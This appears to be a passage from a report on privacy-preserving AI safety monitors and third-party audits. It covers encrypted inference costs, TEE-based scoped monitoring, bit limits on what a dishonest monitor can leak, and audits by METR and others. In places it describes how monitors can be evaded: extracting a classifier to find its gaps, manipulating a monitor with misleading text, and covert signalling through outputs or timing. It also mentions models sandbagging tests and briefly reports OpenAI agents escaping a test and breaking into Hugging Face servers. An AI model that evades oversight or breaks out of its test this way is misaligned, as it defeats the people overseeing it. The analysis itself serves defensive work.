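| Park and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, generating one token | 33 seconds | Eight RTX 4090 GPUs, with only the last 128 of up to 4,096 prompt tokens encrypted |
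| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, generating one token | 5.2 to 6.8 minutes | One A100 GPU |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small, generating one token | 544 seconds | One H100 GPU, with the user offline |

Speeds have improved rapidly. Jayashankar and colleagues ran BERT about nine times faster than the best earlier GPU system, and Kanpak and Unat cut their own time per token from 4,715 seconds to 544. But a 200-token answer would still take nearly two hours at the fastest generation speed in the table.

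Memory is another obstacle. Jayashankar and colleagues calculate that an encrypted run of Llama 3 8B would normally need 112 terabytes, although they found a way to compress the data by a factor of about 100.

Some designs are much faster because the user's computer decrypts intermediate results, does the calculations that are difficult under encryption, and sends back the encrypted results. *CipherGenome* (2026), which applies this idea to DNA sequences, processed 1,024 tokens in 6.85 seconds on two H100 GPUs. It also exchanged 8.94 megabytes per token, or about 9 gigabytes, which would take more than a minute to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

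*Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) warns that a determined user could reconstruct the model's weights from the intermediate results of this approach. If the model were a safety classifier, the user could then study it in private to find out what it misses.

### What size of monitor is practical

A scorer like SealCall's takes 0.176 seconds per message. A bank that needed to check 300,000 messages a month would therefore use less than 15 hours of computing on one processor thread. Most organisations could manage this, even with ten times as many messages.

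Running a BERT-sized classifier at 8.8 seconds per check would keep one of Jayashankar and colleagues' multi-GPU systems busy for the whole month, about 31 days. A bank with very sensitive data might be able to afford this, but it would be hard to justify for ordinary office conversations when a trusted execution environment could do the same work at close to normal speed.

Larger classifiers are too slow to check every message. Llama Guard can classify a message with the first token it generates, so its running time is roughly the time it takes to process the prompt. If each message took 43 seconds, the bank would need five multi-GPU systems running constantly. At the speed Fan and colleagues measured, it would need about 42 H100 GPUs, even for messages of only 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Classifiers that reason before they answer, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, are even less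 practical. At 33 seconds per token, 300 tokens of reasoning would take almost three hours per message.

The bank could run a small encrypted scorer on every message and a larger encrypted classifier only on those the scorer flags. If the scorer flagged 1% of messages, the larger classifier would have 3,000 to check each month, which would take about 36 hours at 43 seconds each. OpenAI already combines small and large classifiers this way on unencrypted text. But under encryption the bank holds the key and has to forward the flagged messages itself, so this works only for a customer that wants to find misuse. The small scorer would also have to catch the serious cases, and SealCall's difficulty with changes in authorisation suggests that this will be hard when monitoring AI agents.

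None of these systems checks for attacks spread across several customers. The usual schemes can compute only on ciphertexts encrypted under the same key, and each customer would have its own key. A provider could store one bank's encrypted messages and compare them with each other, but it couldn't directly compare them with another bank's.

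## Limiting what a monitor may look for and report

Encryption and trusted execution environments (TEEs) can control who reads a conversation, but not what a monitor searches it for. Preventing a search for opposition supporters, for example, also requires limits on the monitor's scope, the set of things it may look for and report. The operator can often change that scope without retraining the model. Pramod and colleagues note that this is true of Meta's Llama Guard 4.

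In 2026, Roy Rinberg and colleagues proposed an "auditor in a box", which sets the scope of monitoring in advance. The customer and the provider both sign a monitoring plan, and a language model inside a TEE runs only the searches the plan allows. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* describes the version for safety monitoring. The design builds on an earlier idea of using an AI model as a go-between.

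### A model as the trusted third party

People who don't trust each other can give their information to someone they all trust, who tells them only the answer they need. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) proposed giving this job to an AI model, an arrangement they call a Trusted Capable Model Environment.

In the simplest example, two people want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much they have. They agree on a model, a prompt, the input each may give (one number) and the output the model may return (only "first" or "second"). Secure multi-party computation already does this efficiently. The model is more useful for questions that nobody can write as a formula, such as whether a series of conversations shows preparation for a cyberattack.

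The arrangement depends on three assumptions:

- The model keeps nothing from the data it sees.
- Information can enter and leave only by fixed routes, and everyone involved can verify those routes, the model and the prompt.
- The model is good enough at the task and does it as everyone involved expects.

A TEE can help with the first two, but not with the model's competence. When Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check 1,000 proposed solutions to a map-colouring type of puzzle, it was right only 35% of the time. It recognised 14% of the valid solutions, and 83% of those it called valid were. These figures imply that about 73% of the solutions were valid, so always answering "valid" would have been much more accurate. Models have improved greatly since then, and ordinary code can check such puzzles perfectly. Still, Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees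 are weaker than cryptographic ones, which are backed by mathematical proofs.

Sealing the model in a TEE also doesn't stop it from revealing secrets in its answers. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working version and asked three models questions about documents that contained protected details. When the questions were designed to extract those details, two of the models revealed some in every answer, and the third did so in more than half.

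Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and added another model to check each answer and rewrite any that leaked. This reduced the leaks to between 1% and 3% of answers. Checking added 8.6 seconds to the 2 to 3 seconds an answer took, and rewriting added another 29.4. Qwen3-8B both checked the answers and scored them for paraphrased leaks, so the score may have missed some of the leaks that the check missed.

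A safety monitor that explained its alerts in free text would need similar checks, but one that could only answer yes or no would not, because a few lines of ordinary code can block any other output.

### One conversation through the auditor in a box

Suppose a bank and its AI provider adopt the system, and an engineer at the bank asks the two questions from the earlier example.

1. The bank and the provider write a plan that specifies the data going in, the model and instructions that will process it, and what may come out. Their policy permits searches for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the only output is one yes or no each week. Both sign it.
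2. The TEE generates a pair of keys and publishes the public one with its attestation. It ties the private key to this exact software on this chip, so altered software can't recover it.
3. On Monday, the engineer asks about security flaws in a supplier's software. On Thursday, the engineer asks what the supplier's security tools can detect. The provider encrypts both conversations with the TEE's public key and stores only the ciphertext.
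4. On Friday, the provider submits a query asking whether the week's conversations, taken together, suggest preparation for a cyberattack. A model in the TEE compares the query with the policy and approves it. It would have rejected a query about the opposition party, and the TEE would never have run it.
5. The TEE decrypts the week's conversations, and an open-weight model answers the query. It connects the engineer's two questions and answers yes.
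6. A filter made of ordinary code checks that the answer is one of the two permitted, then releases it.
7. The bank appeals, because the supplier had hired it to test the software. It submits the contract to the TEE with a second question, which both sides have approved, about whether the contract covers the engineer's work. The TEE answers yes, and the provider drops the matter.
8. A public ledger records the alert, the successful appeal and a few words about the reason, but none of the text.

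The monitor can therefore connect questions from different days, and the provider can't widen the search without a new signature from the bank.

But a language model makes the check in step 4, and a provider might be able to word a broad query so that it passes. The bank could require the plan to list the exact wording of every permitted query, which ordinary code could then enforce. The provider would then need another signature before searching for a new kind of attack.

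The plan also covers only the stored logs. If the provider's main AI model runs outside a TEE, the provider could run a second, secret monitor on the engineer's questions while answering them, and the ledger would not record it.

### What one bit a week allows

The limit on output holds even if the model inside the TEE is faulty or dishonest. If a monitor sends *n* reports, and each is one of *k* possible messages, the reports can carry at most

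*n* log<sub>2</sub> *k*

bits of information. One yes or no each week comes to 52 × log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 52 bits a year. Computers normally use eight bits to store a letter, so that is enough for a six-letter word.

The calculation must include everything the provider can observe. If the monitor can also return an error, there are three possible messages and the limit rises to about 82 bits. If the monitor controls when it reports, the timing carries information too, so it should report at the same time every week.

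*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) applies the same calculation to a system for inspecting private software. An inspector can ask 40 questions per session, and a model can answer only true, false, unsure or error. Each answer therefore carries at most 2 bits, and a session at most 80, too few to reveal a 256-bit encryption key. But four sessions would allow 320 bits, so the limit has to cover all of an inspector's sessions together.

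The public ledger can leak more information than the weekly report. In Rinberg and colleagues' design, a model inside the TEE writes a few words about each successful appeal, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." A 30-character note of letters and spaces can carry 30 × log<sub>2</sub> 27, or about 143 bits, which is as much as nearly three years of weekly reports. If the model instead chose the reason from a fixed list of 16, each note could carry only four bits.

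Even 52 bits could reveal to the provider whether each of 52 named employees supports the opposition, so the scope check is still necessary.

A very tight cap on what a monitor may report can also make it useless. If the bank's employees have 300,000 conversations a month, that is about 69,000 a week. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would produce about 69 false alarms a week, so a weekly yes-or-no report on whether it had flagged anything would practically always be yes. To keep the chance of a false yes below 5% in a given week, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one conversation in 1.4 million.

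The bank and the provider could agree that the monitor will report yes only after 100 or more alarms in a week. This would reveal a large attack but probably miss the engineer's two questions. They could instead allow one bit for each conversation, which would tell the provider which conversations to investigate. That would be 300,000 bits a month, enough for a dishonest monitor to send out a text of about 6,000 words.

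### When the monitor is wrong

Rinberg and colleagues offer two kinds of appeal. The accused party can correct the data, for example by fixing a typing error that caused the alarm, and rerun the search. It can also propose another question whose answer would clear it, such as whether the politician's name in a flagged message is actually the name of one of its products. Both appeals happen inside the TEE, so nobody at the provider has to read the conversation.

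They argue that whenever a flag is wrong, evidence that would clear the accused must exist somewhere. They also suggest that easy appeals would let the monitor be more sensitive, since people could quickly correct its mistakes.

This argument works well for the bank, which has a contract to show. It is weaker for a student who asked the same questions out of curiosity, since such a student rarely has documents to prove it. Appeals also take staff time, which adds up if the monitor reports individual conversations and raises many false alarms.

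Someone could also abuse the process by making small changes to a harmful conversation until the monitor accepted it. The ledger is meant to discourage this by recording rejected appeals as well as successful ones. A long run of failures would suggest that someone was trying to defeat the monitor, since an honest customer would usually have a few quick corrections on record.

### A prototype that keeps the logs

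The auditor in a box is still a prototype, and nobody with a real interest in breaking it has tried to. It runs example plans in a real trusted execution environment (TEE), including one that lets an AI company learn only what share of a user's chats are about work. But anyone can log in as either party and see both sides' data, and a restart may erase the plans.

It also falls short of zero retention, as Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge by calling it "ZDR-lite". The provider keeps the conversations as ciphertext, so a successful attack on the TEE could expose every stored conversation. An attack on a TEE that erases everything after each request would expose much less.

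### Altered data and one-sided monitors

One objection to the proposal is that the parties supply the data themselves and could alter it first. A provider could leave conversations out of the log or add invented ones. The bank could guard against this by recording a hash of each conversation as it happened and having the TEE compare the hashes with the log. Rowstron's system hashes every file at the start and stops if a file later changes, but this doesn't help if the file was false from the beginning. Another suggestion is to let the TEE collect data directly from the provider's data centre, although it would then need access to many more systems.

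The model could also make a mistake, or someone could manipulate it with text written to mislead it. Rinberg and colleagues suggest choosing at random among several approved models for each search, and letting each side add its own filter to detect manipulation. Rowstron's system instead keeps a signed record of everything the model read, so a company that tried to deceive the model would leave evidence for a court.

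Vague questions cause errors even without manipulation. Rowstron had the system inspect 21 pieces of published software, then inspect them again alongside the wrong research papers. It noticed every mismatch, but it also changed 18 of its 63 answers about code quality, even though the code was the same both times. A policy that told a monitor to flag "suspicious" conversations might give similarly unstable results. Rowstron used an emulated TEE and sent data to an outside model, so the experiment tested the model's judgement and not the system's privacy.

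Both sides can inspect an open-weight model, but a wrongdoer can also study it in advance. A secret model would be harder to fool, but if only the provider trusted it, the bank would have to worry about hidden signals. The provider could build the model to answer yes whenever the bank was working on a particular product, whether or not there had been any misuse. The bank might win its appeal, but by then the provider would have learned that the bank was working on that product.

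One reply is that the output cap limits such a leak to a few bits. A stronger safeguard is to have five models from auditors in five countries vote on each answer. If each model were wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only about 0.9% of the time. Real models learn from much of the same text, so their errors probably coincide more often than independent errors would. Voting also makes hidden signals harder to send but doesn't rule them out, because a single dishonest model decides the result when the other four split evenly.

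A broader objection is that any system for monitoring private conversations brings general surveillance closer, because a government could keep the system and change its rules. Supporters can reply that people already tell chatbots their secrets with little protection beyond the company's restraint, so requiring two signatures for a search is an improvement. That is true for a bank that can refuse to sign, but a home user would probably have to accept whatever plan the company wrote, unless an independent body negotiated and signed it on users' behalf.

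### What the law could forbid or require

Laws can limit what monitors look for even when users have no bargaining power. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025) suggests safeguards that US legislators could attach to mandatory monitoring. Automated systems would scan only for specific signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons or hack critical infrastructure. Companies would not hand over unflagged conversations in bulk, and would delete what they collected after a set time unless a warrant required them to keep it. The police could not use the data for other purposes, even if it revealed another crime. Independent boards would check whether the monitoring was gradually expanding, and users could sue if someone improperly accessed or shared their data.

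US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but doesn't require them to look for it. A federal appeals court relied on this difference when it upheld the rule, writing that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". De Mello Barreto warns that a similar rule for AI misuse could encourage companies to stop looking so that they would have nothing to report.

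The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to keep records and report certain transactions. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1974, partly because it covered specific kinds of transactions and didn't give the government direct access to the records without legal process. De Mello Barreto thinks a law on AI conversations might need stronger safeguards, because people reveal much more to a chatbot than to a bank. In 2018, the Court gave phone location records constitutional protection, partly because they were so revealing.

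Public pressure can also push companies to report more. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had described scenarios involving gun violence. Van Dort (2026) writes in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. OpenAI told Canada's AI minister that it banned the account but didn't tell the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

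OpenAI had set that threshold itself. It later made its rule for police referrals "more flexible" after consulting experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement, Global News reports. British Columbia has sued the company for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The province's attorney general has also asked the federal government to change the criminal law to hold AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026).

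The case is a serious challenge to narrow monitoring. A monitor that looked only for biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure would probably have ignored the posts. One that reported a single bit a week could not have identified the account to the police. But with a lower threshold, the police would also go to the homes of more people who were writing fiction or describing their fears. Legislators have to decide which mistake they are more willing to accept, and the decision shouldn't rest with one company.

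Users need to know what a monitor looks for and reports, whatever its scope. A provider could publish the monitor's categories and what it does with each kind of alert, and show the detailed wording only to an independent reviewer. The reviewer could approve changes before they took effect. Users would also need notice of a flag before they could appeal it, although a law could allow a delay when notice would warn a suspect.

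### Contracts, laws and attested programs

A contract, a law and an attested program would each deal differently with a provider that wanted to search for opposition supporters.

| | What happens if the provider tries it? | How would anyone find out? | What can go wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The search runs, but the customer can sue or leave | A leak, a whistleblower or an audit | Most individual users can't negotiate the terms |
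| Law | The search runs, but the provider risks a penalty, and a court may exclude the results | An inspection, a complaint or a lawsuit | Legislators can widen the scope, and other countries may have different rules |
| Attested program with a signed plan | The TEE refuses to run the search | The ledger records the rejected query | The hardware may fail, the model may misjudge the query, or the provider may search elsewhere |

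Only the program can stop the search before it happens, but it cannot restrict a second monitor that the provider runs on another machine. A law can forbid that monitor and give inspectors the right to look for it. A contract can require the provider to pay for the harm and set stricter limits than the law does for a customer with unusually sensitive data.

The program also can't protect users if the government itself wants the political search. The government could order the bank and the provider to sign a new plan, which the TEE would then carry out. The public ledger would show that the plan had changed, unless the government also ordered the provider to stop publishing the ledger.

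## Third-party audits of AI companies' confidential data and models

A law against secret monitors is hard to enforce unless someone, such as an outside auditor, can go into the company and look for them. Auditors can also test whether the declared monitor works, how dangerous a model is, and whether a company follows its own safety rules. This work may require material that the company shows nobody else, so an auditor, like the operator of a safety monitor, can leak or misuse secrets.

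### What each side keeps secret

An AI company guards its model's weights because anyone who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. It also guards its research methods, which competitors could use, and its users' conversations. Privacy laws restrict access to certain datasets, and export controls can stop foreign nationals from seeing some technical information, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). A company may also fear that an auditor with several clients will carry ideas from one to another.

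Auditors guard their test questions because a company that saw them in advance could train its model on the answers, and a good score would then mean little. Some questions are also dangerous to release. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may need an answer key that could help someone make one. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's tests. Auditors can also hide distinctive text in the questions to help show later whether a model was trained on them.

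Companies already share secrets with outsiders in other settings. Before a merger, a "clean team" may study the other firm's confidential records in an isolated system and stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An AI auditor could similarly work in the company's offices or on its monitored laptops. This protects the company better than it protects the auditor, because whoever manages the laptops may be able to watch the tests.

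### What each kind of access can establish

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access that ordinary users had. Deeper access answers different questions:

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether the model shows dangerous abilities in standard tests | Abilities that take more skill to bring out, and systems the company hasn't disclosed |
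| Internal model access, including weights or a version without safeguards | How much harm the model could do if its safeguards failed, and whether it deliberately does badly on tests | Whether customers get the same model with the same settings |
| Documents | What the company's rules are, and how it recorded its decisions | Whether the documents are complete and match what people do |
| Staff | How people make decisions in practice | Anything the staff don't know or are afraid to say |
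| Logs and computing records | Whether tests, releases and reviews of conversations happened as the company reported | Activity that bypassed the logs |

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | What it could still miss |
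|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, and problems in areas the auditor didn't sample |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditor's monitoring equipment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

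They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. The audits they recommend now could therefore catch carelessness and exaggerated claims, but probably not a company that deliberately hid a second monitor.

Even an accurate audit can mislead people about the company as a whole. An auditor might test the main public model while a favoured customer uses a version with fewer safeguards. The company might lower a classifier's sensitivity a week after the audit. A model that passes every test in a single conversation might still help an attacker who spreads the work over several. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover the whole company and their conclusions to lapse when the conditions they were based on change.

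### When an auditor needs to read private conversations

Like the provider, an auditor can measure how much misuse a safety monitor catches by staging attacks from test accounts. Reading real conversations at random is a poor substitute. If one in every million unflagged conversations were harmful, an auditor who read 10,000 of them would have only about a 1% chance of finding one.

To measure false alarms, someone has to read real flagged conversations and judge which flags were mistaken. An auditor that read a random sample of 400 could normally estimate the share of mistaken flags to within about five percentage points. The company could remove names first and record the auditor's access in the same log it uses for its own reviewers. But the users, most of them probably innocent, might never find out that an auditor had read their conversations.

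When customers store the text themselves, the provider can't give an auditor a sample, so the auditor would have to ask many customers for permission. Those who agreed might have the best-run systems and the fewest embarrassing alerts, which would make the sample less representative.

### A safety test that neither side can read

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can hide the company's model from the auditor and the auditor's questions from the company during a test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this that also lets users check that the model they are talking to is the one that was tested.

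1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions, which the company doesn't see.
2. If the model is too large for the TEE, software inside a TEE compresses it and signs a record that the smaller version came from the original.
3. A new TEE starts and proves which software it is running. The auditor encrypts its code and questions for that TEE, and the company encrypts its model for it.
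4. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area from which the test code can't interfere with the rest of the software. It releases a single overall result.
5. The TEE signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, code and questions. A public log records the statement.
6. When a user later sends a question, another TEE answers it, after checking that its model has the hash in the log. The answer comes with a signed record of the model, question, answer and audit result. If the answer reveals a problem that the audit missed, the user can show the record to a regulator.

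The secret test code might leak the company's model weights, but releasing only one result makes this impractical. A percentage with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry about 10 bits, while a model with 8 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each contains 32 billion bits.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, and tested a compressed version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three tests covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. They also ran the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU.

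| | Compressed model in the TEE | Uncompressed model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |

At these prices, the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives a ratio of 21.7, but that matches the cost of an ordinary processor without a TEE. A 100,000-token test would take about 15 hours in the TEE and about eight minutes on the GPU.

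Most of the slowdown came from running the model without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on TEE-protected GPUs to cost as little as five times the normal amount, and Biderman and colleagues' measurements suggest that the slowdown could be far smaller for a model of this size. Cost is therefore not a lasting objection to testing models that fit on one GPU, but the largest models need many GPUs.

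Compression is a more serious problem because the signed record proves where the smaller model came from, but not that it behaves like the original. In the prototype, the two models' scores on knowledge questions differed by 7.5 percentage points, though they also ran with different settings. A company could pass a safety test with the compressed model and then offer customers the full version, with abilities the test never measured.

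The result is also only as reliable as the hardware, since someone with a stolen attestation key could forge a passing score. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit separately on several makers' TEEs, so that people can choose which result to believe. But each TEE would hold the model and the questions, so an attacker would need to break only one TEE to steal both.

In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes a similar system for public agencies that use AI to score funding applications, but cautions, "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision." Attestation shows which model processed which input, and that nobody changed the output. If an auditor's questions are too easy, the score is meaningless even though the TEE certifies it.

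### Answers from data the researchers couldn't see

OpenMined, a nonprofit, builds software that lets researchers study private data without receiving a copy. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two of its pilots.

In 2023 outside researchers studied whether the recommendation system of Dailymotion, a French video platform, gave extra prominence to videos scored as suggestive, sexually or otherwise. They did this without seeing the platform's real data. Dailymotion put the data on a secure server and gave the researchers mock data to write their program with. The company read the program and the researchers' explanation of it, then let it run on the real data. The results showed that the system did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. The arrangement also spared both sides a long legal review.

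The pilot protected confidentiality much better than it guarded against dishonesty by Dailymotion, which supplied the data and could refuse any question. If the company had left out some of the recommendations, the researchers would have had no obvious way to notice.

The second pilot rehearsed a test in which each side keeps something secret from the other. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute, supplied biology questions, and Anthropic supplied a model. A TEE held the questions and the model, and proved that it ran only code that both parties had approved. Anthropic could read the code but not the questions, and the institute could not read the model's weights. Once everything was in place, the test took less than two hours.

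Neither side had real secrets to protect, because the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released publicly in 2019, and the questions were public too. Brundage and colleagues note that OpenMined's system has so far handled only small models that were not used in any company's products. Running it with the largest models would require much more engineering.

Beers and Toner conclude that companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse outside researchers. That conclusion is fair when a company won't answer a simple statistical question about its logs, but too strong when a company is asked to put its best model into a TEE, because a thief would have far more reason to attack that machine than one holding GPT-2. Beers and Toner acknowledge that companies could refuse any question in OpenMined's projects so far. They favour laws requiring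 companies to cooperate with important research, and cite a proposed US law under which the National Science Foundation would vet projects that study social media companies' internal data.

### Evidence that nothing else is running

A sealed test can show that a company ran an approved process, but not that it ran no other process. Rinberg and colleagues, who proposed the auditor in a box, call the first guarantee a positive commitment and the second a negative commitment. There is no negative commitment if the company could run a hidden monitor on another server.

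They propose combining the sealed check with a human auditor inside the company. The auditor gets access to the company's data and part of its code, decides which questions are worth asking, and turns one of them, such as whether the company trains its models on certain personal data, into an automatic check. The check then runs in a TEE and might release only one yes-or-no answer a week. Because the auditor has seen the surrounding systems, they have some basis for saying that the company isn't doing the same thing elsewhere.

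That assurance weakens as engineers change the systems. The auditor therefore has to come back, confirm that each check is still connected to the systems the company actually uses, and look for new questions. How often matters a great deal. If a company runs a secret monitor for *d* days in a year, and an auditor makes *v* unannounced visits on random days, the chance that at least one visit falls in that period is

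1 − (1 − *d*/365)<sup>*v*</sup>.

An auditor who visits four times a year has about a 29% chance of finding a monitor that runs for 30 days, and one who visits 12 times has about a 64% chance. These figures assume that the auditor would recognise the monitor on sight. If the company knew the dates of the visits in advance, it could turn the monitor off.

For their highest assurance level, Brundage and colleagues call for inspections at short notice, a full account of how the company has used its chips, and rewards for employees who report undeclared computing. Accounting for chip use works best for detecting a large secret training run. A small classifier that scans messages for political opinions would use so little computing power that it could easily go unnoticed. But the engineer who built it would know about it, so an auditor looking for this kind of abuse may depend more on staff than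 on measurements.

### METR's work at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a 2025 report on sabotage by its models, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Brundage and colleagues regard the review as one of the first audits at AAL-1. METR acknowledged that its methods would not have held up if a developer had tried to game the review.

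METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May 2026, it concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One reason was that Anthropic relied on an employee survey that METR thought provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Much of the other evidence was also private. METR saw some of it but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

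On 15 October 2026, Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can instead study the information and publish their reasoning. Six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

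The first major result appeared on 5 November, after METR had spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal test results, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

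METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The main calculation gave 1.9, but including other companies' models reduced it to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations for the gap are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

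Readers would need to see the evidence to choose between interpretations, but Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

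Anthropic's reason is plausible, since research methods that speed up one company could speed up others. But the same information is commercially valuable, and Anthropic decided what to remove. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Because METR can disclose that material was redacted, readers at least know that the public report is incomplete.

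The best evidence that METR's access was worthwhile comes from comparing two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 for one important indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

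A reader of the public version alone could easily have imagined a much smaller figure than Anthropic's central estimate, though the public wording was not false and Anthropic privately thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

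### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors often learn about a company from its employees, who may worry about what they are allowed to share. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides disagree about the reason, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026).

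OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what they had shared or which policies they had broken.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over the way he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni was working with other companies on ways to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired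 them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has to be able to discipline people who leak secrets, even if they leak them to an auditor. But employees will probably tell auditors less if they don't know which conversations might get them fired. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

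A company could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing with the auditor, before the audit begins, on what employees may discuss and how they may send documents. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and independent mediation when a company and its auditor disagree about access. An auditor could also interview staff without managers present and leave their names out of its notes. In a small team, managers might still guess who reported a problem to the auditor.

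METR has also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and in October 2026 it reported several gaps.

### What the law provides

METR works at Anthropic and OpenAI with their permission. The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the European market, The Next Web reported that month. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

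By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating advanced AI, according to the publication Transformer. None had become law. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

Anthropic signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI's embedded assessments are also voluntary. A company can withdraw from these arrangements more easily than from a legal inspection.

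Brundage and colleagues prefer that private organisations carry out most audits while governments set minimum standards, accredit auditors and punish negligence. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology, and that private auditing spreads power over AI among more institutions. The main weakness of private auditors is that they can't force a company to grant access. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor should count a refusal without good reason against the company, as financial auditors do.

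Government inspectors also create a new surveillance risk, because an official who can search user logs to test a safety monitor could search them for political opinions too. Lawmakers could apply to inspectors the limits that De Mello Barreto suggests for monitoring, such as a ban on using the data for other purposes. A private auditor might resist an improper request, but a court could still order it to hand over any conversations it had copied. Both kinds of inspector would create less risk if they examined conversations on the company's systems and took away only their findings.

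### Who checks the auditor

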